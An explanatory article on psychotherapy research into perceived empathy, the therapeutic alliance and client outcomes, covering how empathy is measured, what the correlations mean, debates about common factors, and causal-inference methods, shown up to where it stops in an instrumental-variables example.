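# Does perceived empathy help or harm when the helper lacks understanding?

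## What do "perceived empathy" and "understanding" mean in a helping relationship?

Perceived empathy is how much a person feels that their helper understands and cares about them. The idea comes mainly from research on psychotherapy, where the American psychologist Carl Rogers and his followers put empathy at the centre of treatment in the 1940s and 1950s. Therapy clients who feel understood tend to do better, but researchers have found a much less clear link between how well therapists actually understand clients and how those clients fare. This raises the question of what happens when a helper comforts people without understanding what is wrong. A "helper" here is anyone who gives support, whether a therapist, a volunteer, a friend or an AI assistant. The person being helped is a "client" in therapy and a "user" with an AI assistant.

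Suppose a man is promoted and discovers that his predecessor signed off safety inspections that nobody carried out. He can't decide whether to report it. He tells a counsellor that he has hardly slept since the promotion and feels sick every Sunday evening. The counsellor leans forward and says, "That's an enormous weight to carry. You're afraid of letting everyone down." The man isn't afraid of that, but he nods, says yes, it has been a lot, and goes home feeling better.

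The counsellor's words and manner are an empathic signal, which is anything a helper says or does to show understanding or care, whether or not either is present. Perceived empathy is the man's sense that the counsellor has grasped his trouble. Understanding, which the counsellor partly lacks, is a correct grasp of what the man feels, means and needs, and of the facts of his situation. A helper can recognise someone's mood but mistake its cause. Here the counsellor is right that the man is under strain, which is probably why the man welcomes the reply.

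Perceived empathy and understanding can each occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | The helper understands | The helper does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| **The client feels understood** | The man feels heard, and the counsellor has learned about the inspections. | The man feels heard, and the counsellor takes the problem for self-doubt. |
| **The client does not feel understood** | The counsellor has worked out the problem but sounds brisk, and the man feels judged. | The counsellor takes the problem for self-doubt, and the man notices. |

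The man can say "no, it isn't that" when he notices the mistake, which lets the counsellor try again. But if he feels heard despite being misread, he has no complaint to make and the counsellor has no reason to ask anything further.

Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, who began testing Rogers's ideas as a graduate student, drew similar distinctions. *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) describes a helper's inner response to another person's experience, then the expression of that response, then the other person's awareness of being understood. Each step can fail. A therapist may understand an anxious client but hesitate to interrupt or run out of time, or the client may mishear what the therapist says. In Barrett-Lennard's account, a therapist who mirrors a client's words with a concerned manner but lacks the inner response has not expressed empathy. The term "empathic signal"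 deliberately covers replies with or without that response, because the client may have no way to tell them apart.

The counsellor's reply was also an empathic reflection, which puts the client's experience into words to show that the helper has understood it. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones), treats this technique separately from therapist empathy. The example shows why, since anyone could say the counsellor's sentence, even without empathy.

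### Rogers's conditions and the alliance

In a 1957 paper, Rogers proposed six conditions that he thought both necessary and sufficient for a client's personality to change in therapy:

1. Two people are in psychological contact.
2. The client is in a state of incongruence, a mismatch between experience and self-image that leaves the client vulnerable or anxious.
3. The therapist is congruent, or genuine, in the relationship and does not put on a front.
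4. The therapist feels unconditional positive regard for the client, a warm acceptance that does not depend on what the client says or does.
5. The therapist has an empathic understanding of how things look from the client's side, and tries to convey it.
6. The client perceives this regard and empathy, at least to a minimal degree.

Genuineness and the client's perception both matter in later arguments. According to Rogers, a therapist will not help if they understand the client perfectly but never convey it, or if they convey an understanding they don't have. Rogers's definition of empathy, which Barrett-Lennard quotes, requires the therapist to perceive the client's frame of reference "with accuracy". Genuineness does not guarantee accuracy. The counsellor in the example was wrong but may have been entirely sincere.

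The other main concept in this research is the alliance, which concerns what client and helper do together, whereas Rogers's conditions mostly concern what the therapist feels and conveys. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) defined the alliance by an agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and the development of bonds. A behaviour therapist might ask a client to keep a daily record of assertive and submissive acts, while a psychoanalyst asks for free association. Bordin thought that such tasks work only if the therapist can link them vividly to the client's own sense of the difficulty. The bonds differ too, since handing someone a form builds a different relationship from sharing one's own feelings. Bordin expected the concept to apply beyond therapy, for instance to teachers and students, or to community groups and their leaders.

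*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) quotes "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on" as typical questionnaire items. It also points out that an observer can pick out a single empathic reply but not a single reply that is "the alliance", which builds up over the whole course of the work. The definition requires agreement but not correctness. If the counsellor and the sleepless man agreed to work on his confidence, settled on exercises for it and liked each other very much, they would have a strong alliance even though the goal was wrong.

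### How to read r and d

Researchers usually report how closely two such measures are related as a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 0 the measures have no straight-line relation, and at 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line. The square of *r* is the share of variance (how much people's scores differ) that the two measures have in common.

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, report a correlation of .28 between therapist empathy and outcome. Outcome here should mean change in symptoms or in how a person's life goes, not satisfaction with the help, though reviewers of this research have often counted that too. Squaring .28 gives .078, so empathy and outcome share about 8% of their variance. The other 92% of the variation in outcome reflects other factors, including measurement error.

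The other common figure is the standardised difference, *d*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Elliott and colleagues give *r* = .28 as equivalent to *d* = .58. The conversion compares two equally large groups of clients, one whose therapists score one standard deviation above average on empathy and one whose therapists score one below. With a correlation of .28, the expected outcome is .28 standard deviations above average in the first group and .28 below in the second, a gap of .56. Dividing this by the spread that remains within each group, √(1 − .28²) = .96, gives .58.

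On a depression questionnaire where scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the high- and low-empathy groups would differ by about 6 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average client in the high-empathy group would do better than roughly 72% of the low-empathy group. So "8% of variance" and "*d* = .58" describe the same finding, although the first makes it sound much smaller. Neither figure shows whether empathy caused the difference.

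### Four ways of measuring empathy

Psychotherapy has no agreed definition of empathy. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, complain of a "confusing welter" of measures and sort them into four kinds by who does the judging and what they compare.

Client ratings are the most direct measure of perceived empathy, and they are usually collected with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. In its most widely used form, clients rate 64 statements about their therapist from −3 (a strong no) to +3 (a strong yes), with 16 statements each on empathic understanding, level of regard, unconditionality and congruence. *Measuring the relationship conditions in person-centred and experiential psychotherapies* (Freire and Grafanaki, 2010) reproduces one empathy item, which says that the therapist "realises what I mean even when I have difficulty in saying it". Half of the statements are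 worded negatively, such as one about a therapist whose responses are so fixed and automatic that the client can't get through. The sleepless man could honestly give the counsellor high marks on this inventory.

Therapists rate their own empathy on nearly the same items. They rate, for example, how well they can tell what the client means even when the client has difficulty saying it. These ratings measure how well helpers believe they understand, so a confident but mistaken helper will score well. *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training* (Jaeken, Zech and colleagues, 2017) studied 72 psychology students who each tried to help a person playing a client. Before a 12-hour course, the students who took it rated their helping skills and attitudes (empathy, warmth and genuineness) more highly than the people playing the clients did. Afterwards the two sets of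 ratings matched. This is some improvement, but the study compared the students' ratings with the other person's impression, so the students may have learned to predict how they come across rather than how well they understand.

For observer ratings, trained judges listen to recordings of sessions. In the 1960s Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff devised a nine-point scale of "Accurate Empathy", which judges typically apply to two to five minutes of a session. At the bottom of the scale, the therapist misses even the client's most obvious feelings. At the top, the therapist responds unerringly to the full range of them. Freire and Grafanaki describe an experiment, published in 1966, in which Truax cut everything the client said from a set of recordings and compared judges' ratings of the cut and uncut versions. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the two sets correlated at .68. Truax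 replied to his critics, Jack Chinsky and Julian Rappaport, that the judges had been trained to listen to the therapist and ignore the client. Chinsky and Rappaport asked how anyone could assess the accuracy of a therapist's empathy without hearing the client, and suspected that the judges were reacting to tone of voice or style of speech.

The critics seem to be right. Despite its name, the scale mostly measures the empathic signal. Some later observer scales measure this signal more explicitly. For example, a sample item from the Therapist Empathy Scale, quoted in *Formality in psychotherapy*, concerns whether the therapist speaks with energy and varies their vocal pitch to suit the client's mood.

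Empathic accuracy is the only one of the four that checks the helper's account against the client's own. In the older procedure, therapists fill in a personality scale or symptom list as they think the client would, and researchers compare the answers with the client's. The psychologist William Ickes developed a newer method that works moment by moment. The client watches a recording of the conversation, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The helper then watches the same recording and guesses what the client was thinking or feeling at each of those points, and judges score how well the guesses match. The method is slow, and researchers have seldom used it on professional helpers. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* (2024) lists 79 studies that used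 it. Only six tested caregivers or counsellors, while 24 tested romantic couples.

Even empathic accuracy is narrower than understanding. The counsellor could predict the man's symptoms almost perfectly (poor sleep, nausea, worry) and still know nothing about the inspections. Empathic accuracy is also scored against the client's own account, so the measure misses cases where the client has misjudged the situation and a good helper would notice.

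### How far the measures agree

Elliott and colleagues report in their 2011 review that these measures generally correlate only weakly with one another. In one study that Freire and Grafanaki describe, 28 clients watched a video of their session and rated how understood they had felt at particular replies. Their ratings of single replies correlated with observers' ratings at only .10 to .27. Averaging over episodes or whole sessions raised the correlation to .42, which is still only about 18% shared variance. Jeanne Watson and Maureen Prosser obtained a correlation of .66 with another observer scale, but only after cutting it from 22 items to the nine that correlated best with clients' ratings in the same data. The 22-item version had shown no significant correlation with those ratings, and the nine-item version might well show a lower one in a new sample.

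Therapists and clients don't agree much either. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists rated themselves as significantly more empathic when they focused on emotions than when they focused on solutions, but clients' average ratings on the same kind of scale were nearly identical (58.4 and 58.2).

Bad instruments partly explain these results for the early observer scales, but they are a poor explanation of the gap between clients and therapists, because the Barrett-Lennard forms are fairly reliable and have closely matched wording. Barrett-Lennard expected low correlations anyway, since so much can go wrong between one person's understanding and another's sense of it. The scales also measure different things. Bennett-Weston, Maltby and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)*, use a six-part definition of empathy: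 exploring, understanding, shared understanding, feeling, therapeutic action and maintaining boundaries. "Shared understanding" means telling the patient what one has understood to check that it is right. They note that one common scale concentrates on the cognitive parts of empathy and another on how well the practitioner relates to the patient, which may add to the gap between practitioners' and patients' ratings.

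Different people disagree about empathy, but the same person's ratings of supposedly different qualities tend to be correlated. In Alan Gurman's 1977 review of more than 20 studies, most of which used the Barrett-Lennard inventory, empathy ratings correlated on average at .62 with ratings of genuineness and .53 with ratings of positive regard, according to Elliott and colleagues (2011). This means that empathy shared 38% of its variance with genuineness and 28% with positive regard. Its correlation with unconditionality was only .28. The longer, book-chapter version of Elliott, Bohart and colleagues' *Empathy* (2011) also cites an analysis in which empathy, regard and genuineness all lined up almost completely with a single overall factor, though analyses of individual items have sometimes found empathy to be distinct from the other qualities.

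The therapeutic alliance correlates with perceived empathy at .50 and with perceived genuineness at .59, according to *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2016), a meta-analysis of 53 studies. Empathy is more closely related to the bond between therapist and client than to their agreement on tasks and goals, according to the book-chapter version of *Empathy*.

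The correlations could arise because therapists who understand people well also tend to be warm and genuine, and clients report all three correctly. They could also arise because clients who like their therapist rate everything higher. Either way, a client's high empathy score may owe as much to warmth and trust as to any particular experience of being understood. The sleepless man would have given a high score to a counsellor who had never heard about the inspections.

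## How closely do the alliance and perceived empathy go with better outcomes?

Clients who have a strong alliance with their therapist, or who feel that the therapist understands them, tend to have better outcomes. Researchers have repeatedly found both associations, which are moderate, with correlations of about .28.

The largest body of evidence on the alliance comes from Flückiger and colleagues, who in 2018 pooled 306 studies from 1978 to 2017, covering 295 separate samples and more than 30,000 adults in face-to-face therapy. Each study measured the alliance during therapy, most often with a client questionnaire, and how the client was doing at the end. The average correlation was .278, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true average plausibly lies) from .256 to .299. An earlier round of the same project found the same average in 2011. Only 2% of the samples showed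 a negative correlation.

If alliance and outcome scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .278 means that 59% of clients in the stronger half for alliance are also in the better half for outcome (½ + arcsin(.278)/π). Among clients in the weaker half for alliance, the figure is 41%. With no association, both figures would be 50%. A strong alliance is therefore a favourable sign, but about four in ten clients who have one still end up in the worse half for outcome.

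In 2018, Elliott and colleagues reported a correlation of .28 between empathy and outcome, based on 82 samples with 6,138 clients. The confidence interval, .23 to .33, is wider than the one for the alliance. Alliance and perceived empathy correlate with each other at about .50, so together they would account for roughly 10% of the variance in outcome, less than the 16% obtained by adding their separate shares.

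### Treatment over the internet

Many people now receive psychological treatment through online lessons and exercises, sometimes with support from a clinician by message or video. In 2018 Flückiger and colleagues analysed 23 samples of clients treated online, by phone or by video, and found a correlation of .275 between alliance and outcome, nearly the same as in face-to-face therapy. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026), a larger analysis that combines 82 correlations from 40 samples with 2,864 participants, reports a lower average of .21.

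When that average is broken down, agreement on tasks correlated with outcome at .25, agreement on goals at .19, and the bond, the part closest to perceived empathy, at only .12. In online treatment, improvement seems to go more closely with clients' sense that the exercises suit them than with their sense that someone cares about them.

This may not carry over to ordinary therapy, since some online clients have hardly anyone to form a bond with. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* describes a trial that compared an online programme without support to versions with text or video support, in people with mild distress who were coping well in daily life. A stronger and faster-growing alliance predicted fewer symptoms in the video group, but the alliance did not consistently predict outcome in the other two groups. The 2026 meta-analysis, however,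 found no systematic difference between treatments with and without face-to-face contact. One trial is not enough to overturn that result, though the meta-analysis describes these comparisons as exploratory.

### How solid are the numbers?

Correlations in individual studies vary widely around the average of .28. For example, Flückiger and colleagues list a correlation of .45 for a depression trial by Arnow and colleagues with 224 clients, and zero for one by Stiles-Shields and colleagues with 290. The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. It was 71% for the alliance in 2018 and 73% for empathy in Elliott and colleagues' 2011 review.

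The alliance correlated less strongly with outcome in treatment for substance use (.14) and eating disorders (.15) than in treatment for depression (.26) and post-traumatic stress disorder (.31). It also correlated less strongly with dropout (.18) than with scores on a common depression questionnaire (.28), but researchers used dropout as an outcome mainly in substance-use studies, so it is hard to tell whether the measure or the client group made the difference. In the 2011 review, empathy seemed to matter more with less experienced therapists, but this result was significant only when Elliott and colleagues counted each correlation separately, not when they averaged the correlations within each study.

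The correlation also varied with timing. It was .22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and .30 when they measured it near the end of therapy. Clients who fill in the questionnaire near the end already know whether they are feeling better, which may affect what they say about the therapist.

Publication bias is probably not a large problem for the alliance figure. Researchers are more likely to publish a strong correlation than a weak one, which inflates averages. Flückiger and colleagues included 53 unpublished samples and found no sign that small studies with weak results were missing. They calculated that it would take more than 1,000 hidden studies to bring the average down to zero. These checks can't detect whether researchers tried several outcome scales and reported only the one that correlated best, but this would have to be very common to produce the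 whole effect. Publication bias is a greater concern for the empathy evidence, at least in the 2011 review, which included only published studies.

Another weakness of the empathy figure is that some of the "outcomes" are close to being empathy ratings themselves. The 2011 review counted client satisfaction and clients' ratings of progress straight after a session, as well as symptom change. Someone who has just felt deeply understood will usually say they are satisfied. Elliott and colleagues acknowledged that satisfaction ratings begin to overlap with empathy, and found that empathy predicted such global measures slightly better than it predicted others.

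The alliance data allow a partial check on whether clients simply give high marks to everything. If they did, the correlation should shrink when somebody else judges the outcome. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of .25 when clients rated their own outcome, .22 when independent observers did, and .23 for other sources such as days of sobriety or return to hospital. These differences were not statistically significant, so general goodwill towards the therapist can't explain most of the alliance correlation. This may not hold for empathy to the same degree.

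### What "regardless of technique" means

Psychotherapists often say that the relationship predicts outcome regardless of technique. What the evidence supports is that the correlation is about as large in one school of therapy as in another. Flückiger and colleagues compared these groups:

| Type of therapy | Samples | Correlation between alliance and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural | 72 | .20 |
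| Counselling | 26 | .23 |
| Psychodynamic | 57 | .24 |
| Humanistic | 11 | .26 |
| Interpersonal | 9 | .28 |
| Mixed or unspecified | 98 | .24 |

Most of these figures are below .278 because the comparison adjusts for studies that reported several outcomes. The differences between the groups were not significant, but some rows have only nine or eleven samples, so a modest difference would be hard to detect. Elliott and colleagues likewise found that empathy predicted outcome across theoretical orientations.

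Technique can affect outcomes even if the alliance predicts improvement equally well in different therapies. Suppose that a clinic offers two therapies for panic attacks. Clients in one end up with two fewer attacks a month on average, and clients in the other with six fewer. Within each therapy, clients with stronger alliances tend to improve more, and the correlation is .28 in both, even though one therapy reduces attacks three times as much. The correlation measures how closely alliance and improvement go together within a group, so it would not change if everyone in the group improved by an extra four attacks a month.

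The alliance is also partly about technique. Flückiger and colleagues print an exchange from the fifth session of a cognitive behavioural treatment for generalised anxiety disorder, in which the therapist wants the client to keep a diary of thoughts and the client calls it "damned silly stuff". The therapist doesn't insist. They discuss the objection, and the client admits to being afraid of what an honest look at a wilder, younger self might lead to. The therapist then asks whether the client's wife reads the diary. If they find a way of keeping the diary that the client can accept, the alliance improves because the technique has begun to make sense. A questionnaire that measures agreement on tasks will record this improvement, and the result will look like evidence for "the relationship".

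### Why do different therapies have similar results?

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the average results of different treatments to find out whether technique matters, and the results have been surprisingly even. *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent* describes the puzzle left by influential reviews in 1975 and 1980: therapists used very different methods, but their clients seemed to do about equally well. Psychologists call this the "Dodo bird verdict", after the dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares that everyone has won the race.

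Individual trials sometimes find that one therapy works better than another. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) describe a trial in which 38% of couples had divorced four years after behavioural marital therapy, compared with 3% after insight-based therapy. Neil Jacobson, a leading figure in behavioural marital therapy, objected that the insight therapists had relied on sensitive general skills that their manual allowed and the behavioural manual did not mention. His objection may have been fair, but he was defending the behavioural technique by attributing the insight therapists' success to skills that any good therapist could use.

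Bruce Wampold, one of the main defenders of the equal-outcomes finding, explains it by "common factors". Cuijpers (2019) describes these as whatever all therapies share, such as the alliance, the client's expectations, and an explanation of what is wrong and what can be done about it. In Wampold's contextual model, which *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* summarises, therapy is a social healing practice that works in three ways. It gives the client an empathic relationship, offers a plausible explanation of their distress that gives them hope, and leads them to do things that are good for them. In a medical model, by contrast, specific procedures produce the benefit, as a drug does.

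The contextual model requires the explanation to be plausible to the client, but not necessarily correct, so a helper who misunderstands the problem could still help in some ways. The counsellor who decided that the sleepless man lacked confidence could give him a believable account of his trouble, raise his hopes, and get him exercising and seeing friends again. He might well sleep better, but the counselling would not help him decide whether to report the inspections.

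Defenders of specific ingredients reply that two treatments can produce the same average result in different ways. Cognitive therapy might relieve depression by changing how people interpret events, and interpersonal therapy by mending their relationships, in which case both techniques would be working. An average over many disorders can also hide real differences. If one therapy is better for panic and another for grief, the two can come out equal overall. Critics of the Dodo bird verdict therefore point to particular disorders for which one treatment has worked better than another.

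Dismantling studies offer a more direct test. *Where are the specific ingredients* explains that these studies compare a complete therapy with a version that lacks the supposedly essential part. If clients do worse without that part, it was contributing something. Clients have generally done about as well without it, which Wampold takes as evidence for common factors.

This supports Wampold's view, but "no significant difference" in a small trial is weak evidence. Suppose the missing ingredient has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about half the gap between high- and low-empathy therapists. A trial would need about 175 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. With 25 in each group, the chance is below 20%, so most such trials would find no significant difference even though the ingredient worked.

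The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Laska (2014) argues that researchers have wrongly pushed common factors aside, but does not want to discard treatments that have passed controlled trials. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* points out that common factors depend on the therapist using some credible technique, since the therapist and client need tasks to agree on and the client needs a method to have confidence in.

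For the same reason, it makes little sense to credit one percentage of improvement to the relationship and another to technique. *From Therapeutic Factors to Mechanisms of Change in the Creative Arts Therapies* gives the example of a technique that helps because the client trusts the therapist or is eager to change. Without either the technique or the trust, the benefit may disappear. *The first session is the one that counts* concludes that nobody yet knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific ones or both. That seems right as far as the averages go, since either theory could predict similar average results.

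### Therapists and college professors

In an experiment published in 1979, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley tried to separate the effects of the relationship from those of technique. Experienced psychotherapists treated 15 college students, most of them depressed or anxious, for a limited number of sessions. Another 15 students with similar problems saw college professors with no training in therapy, whom the researchers had picked for their ability to form warm, understanding relationships. On average, the professors' clients improved as much as the therapists' clients.

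This study is much too small to prove that training is useless, though people have often cited it that way. With 15 clients in each group, even a result of exactly zero difference would be compatible with a true advantage of about 0.7 standard deviations for either group, which is larger than the 0.58 gap between clients of high- and low-empathy therapists. The clients were also all students at one university, and averages for such small groups can hide some who did very well and others who did badly.

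The study also does not show that warmth was what helped. *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015) explains that Strupp and Hadley never meant to test the value of training. They used professors as a comparison group who would supply the relationship without the technique. But the professors also supplied regular meetings, attention and the expectation of help, and the study had no group of cold professors for comparison. Strupp later wrote that he and Hadley should have matched the therapists and professors on warmth before the study began. The professors are also a poor stand-in for a helper who is warm but mistaken, because the researchers chose them partly for being understanding.

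Larger reviews reached similar conclusions about training. According to *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*, Joseph Durlak reviewed more than 40 direct comparisons in 1979 and concluded that helpers without graduate training in therapy did at least as well as professionals. *Another dodo bird verdict* (1995) reviewed the main criticisms of such studies and found no flaws that consistently biased the results against professionals.

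Anderson and colleagues reworked the 1979 design to test interpersonal skill directly. They recruited 23 doctoral students as therapists, 11 in clinical psychology and 12 in other subjects, such as biology and history. They chose students who scored either very high or very low on a social skills questionnaire. The students also watched eight video clips of actors playing difficult clients, such as an angry one who says "You can't help me", and replied as if they were the therapist. To count as highly skilled, a student needed a high questionnaire score and above-average ratings for these replies.

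The researchers then randomly assigned distressed undergraduates to a skilled or unskilled therapist, who either had or hadn't been trained, or to no treatment. Forty-five clients saw a therapist for up to seven sessions, and 20 students went untreated. The therapists' training made a negligible difference to outcome, but their skill made a clear difference. Clients of skilled therapists improved more on general symptoms, on problems with other people and on a clinician's rating of how well they were functioning. They also reported better alliances from the first session. Clients of unskilled therapists did better than untreated students on only two of the seven measures.

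This study is better evidence than the 1979 one that what the helper brings to the relationship matters, but it was also small. With 23 therapists, a few unusually good or bad ones could sway the result, and the "trained" therapists were still students. The clients had not been looking for help until the researchers approached them. The measure of interpersonal skill included verbal fluency, persuasiveness and hopefulness as well as warmth. One of its ten items was "empathic accuracy", but the judges were rating replies to actors and had no client's own account to check them against.

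## Does a warm relationship cause improvement, or only accompany it?

Stronger alliances go with better outcomes, with a correlation of about .28. This may be because a good relationship helps people recover, but the correlation could also arise in at least three other ways even if the relationship had no effect.

One possibility is that early improvement raises alliance ratings. Suppose the sleepless man takes a week's leave after his second session and finally gets some rest. He credits the counselling, rates the counsellor highly at session three, and is still doing well when therapy ends. Anyone who compared his early alliance score with his outcome would count his case as evidence that the alliance helped. This could happen often, since people who improve early usually finish well. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues,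 2020) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Beard and Delgadillo that found a correlation of .40 between early response and final outcome, which is higher than the correlation between alliance and outcome.

Another possibility is that some people both bond easily and recover easily. A trusting person with close friends may get on with almost any therapist, and may recover from depression sooner than someone who is isolated and suspicious.

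Expectation could also produce both the warm relationship and the improvement. Someone who arrives convinced that therapy works may like the therapist more and feel better because they have hope. But expectation is an alternative explanation only if the client had it before meeting the therapist. If the therapist's warmth created the hope, then the warmth caused the improvement through hope.

### Adjusting for other factors

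Researchers can test whether the correlation remains after they adjust for other differences between clients. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) pooled 60 samples with 6,061 participants. Some studies had adjusted for clients' characteristics at intake, some for what happened in treatment (such as how closely the therapist followed the method), and some for both. The correlation stayed between .23 and .31 with or without these adjustments.

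So the intake characteristics researchers usually record probably don't explain the whole association. But researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, and they can't easily measure everything that might make a person both easy to bond with and quick to recover.

Other researchers have tested whether the alliance is a mediator, meaning a step through which therapy produces its effect. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, list the usual requirements for a mediator. Treated clients must improve more than untreated ones and change more on the mediator. Clients who change most on the mediator must improve most, and the effect of treatment must shrink or disappear once the analysis holds the mediator constant. These requirements are hard to apply to the alliance, because people on a waiting list have no therapist and so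 no alliance to compare.

A systematic review found that the alliance mediated outcomes in 26 of 37 articles (70.3%). That count doesn't show how large the effect was, and the studies differed in when they measured the alliance and how they analysed it. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Strappini, Socci and colleagues, 2022) lists the six standards that the review applied: random assignment, a control group, at least 40 participants, more than one possible mediator, alliance measurements at two or more times, and experimental manipulation of the alliance. Experimental manipulation matters most here because, without it, a hidden factor that improves both the alliance and the symptoms can produce the same mediation result as a real causal effect.

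In their own review, Strappini and colleagues describe a more specific way the alliance might work. In exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a client who fears contamination might touch a door handle and then not wash. In three small studies, with 28 to 37 patients each, alliance was linked to outcome through adherence, meaning how fully patients carried out the treatment. If this is right, the relationship helps because people are more willing to do something frightening for a therapist they trust. The same trust would presumably make them more willing to do exercises that don't suit their problem.

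Cuijpers and colleagues required more than evidence of mediation to count a factor as a proven mechanism. The factor must change before the outcome does, and more of it should bring more improvement. Researchers must also rule out third variables, support the claim with experiments, and have a strong theory of how the factor works. Cuijpers and colleagues concluded that no factor, whether common to all therapies or specific to one, had met all of these criteria.

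That verdict applies to techniques as much as to relationships, and it is partly about how therapy works. People can know that something is a cause without knowing every step, as Cuijpers and colleagues' comparison with smoking and lung cancer illustrates. So a factor may fail the full test and still have an effect. The gaps in the evidence on third variables and from experiments are more serious, because they leave open whether the alliance has any effect at all.

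### Comparing clients with themselves

Researchers can control for some third variables by comparing each client only with themselves. Suppose Maria usually rates her alliance at 6.5 out of 7 and Tom usually rates his at 4.5. Maria may do better than Tom for many reasons unrelated to therapy. In a within-person analysis, researchers ignore the gap between them and check whether, after a session he rated at 5.5, Tom has fewer symptoms than he usually does. His upbringing, his personality and the severity of his problem at the start don't change from week to week, so they can't explain the difference.

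Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues applied this method to 17 datasets from nine countries, with 5,350 patients. They used the first seven sessions, for which they had about five measurements per patient. Patients usually rated their symptoms just before a session and the alliance just after it. The main equation was, in simplified form:

symptoms before the next session = *b*₁ × alliance after this session + *b*₂ × symptoms before this session + error

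Each score is a deviation from the patient's own average, in units of the patient's own standard deviation. The term *b*₂ takes account of how the patient was already doing. A similar equation runs the other way, from symptoms to the alliance. The results were:

| Earlier measure | Later measure | Typical gap | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance after a session | Symptoms before the next session | 1 week | −.065 (−.092 to −.038) |
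| Symptoms before a session | Alliance after the same session | 50 minutes | −.148 (−.215 to −.081) |

Both effects are negative, so a better alliance than usual preceded fewer symptoms, and more symptoms than usual preceded a worse alliance. Early improvement does seem to raise alliance ratings, as in the first rival explanation, but that doesn't account for everything. The second effect looks more than twice as large, but the two aren't directly comparable because the second spans an hour and the first spans a week, which leaves much more time for other things to intervene.

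The effect of the alliance is also small. If a patient's depression score typically varies by 5 points from week to week, a session with an alliance one standard deviation better than usual would precede a score about a third of a point lower. Flückiger and colleagues describe an "upward spiral" in which alliance and symptoms improve each other, but on average each improvement is followed by only a small further one. An alliance one standard deviation above usual predicts symptoms .065 standard deviations lower, which in turn predicts an alliance only about .01 standard deviations higher (.065 × .148). The spiral may be somewhat stronger than this, since analyses based on so few sessions tend to underestimate how much carries over from one session to the next.

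The association was stronger in patients who generally had good alliances and weaker in those with severe symptoms. It would be roughly −.09 for a patient one standard deviation above average on the alliance and roughly −.04 for one equally far below. A better session therefore predicted the least relief for patients who had both severe symptoms and a generally weak alliance with their therapist.

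Comparing people with themselves does not remove influences that change from week to week. A client who makes up with an estranged sister may feel warmer towards everyone, including the therapist, and be less depressed the following week. Each client also gave both ratings, so a general change in outlook could affect both.

Another weakness is that the equation has no term for session number. If most clients improve over the first weeks and also come to trust their therapist, later sessions will combine high alliance scores with low symptom scores even if neither influences the other. Controlling for the previous symptom score removes some of this shared trend, but probably not all of it, because a single questionnaire is a noisy measure. But therapy is supposed to produce gradual improvement, so removing the trend completely might also remove part of a real effect.

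### Rating a therapist whom the client has not met

Patients' ratings of the alliance can change before they meet their therapist. *Therapeutic Change May Begin before the Therapist and Patient Ever Meet* (2025) reports on a randomised trial for depression in which 100 patients rated the alliance twice before meeting their therapist and then every week. Patients whose ratings improved between the first two measurements went on to have a better course of alliance and symptoms, even after the researchers controlled for patients' initial level, previous experience of treatment and expectations of how much treatment would help.

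The therapist can't have caused this early change, since the patient knew nothing yet about the therapist's manner. At that stage the questionnaire must measure something the patient brings, such as a growing readiness to trust someone or a hopeful picture of what the therapist will be like. This probably still affects the answers after therapy begins, so that a high rating in week four reflects both what the patient brought and how the therapist behaved.

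The finding also affects how to interpret the within-person results. Cuijpers and colleagues describe Sigal Zilcha-Mano's distinction between a person's general tendency to form satisfying relationships (the "trait-like" alliance) and changes in the alliance during therapy (the "state-like" alliance). Zilcha-Mano suggested that these changes might be therapeutic in themselves, and within-person analysis is meant to isolate them. But the 100 patients were already changing before they met a therapist. If that change continued into the first weeks of therapy, it could raise alliance ratings and lower symptoms at the same time, and comparing patients with themselves would not remove its effect.

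Expecting to get better doesn't seem to be the explanation either, because the researchers controlled for it. But expecting to be treated kindly is different, and a patient may have one expectation without the other. The therapist's behaviour may still have an effect, but a client's alliance score alone is a poor measure of that behaviour.

### Instrumental variables

Economists and medical statisticians often use instrumental variables to estimate an effect when hidden factors might distort the estimate. An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

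Suppose a clinic holds a lottery for free counselling. Of the winners, 60% attend, and nobody else can. Six months later, the winners score 3 points better on average than the losers. Winning had nothing to do with motivation, so this comparison avoids the problem with comparing people who attended with people who didn't, which is that those who attended may have been more motivated. If winning helps only those who attend, they account for the whole difference, so attending improved their scores by 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points on average.

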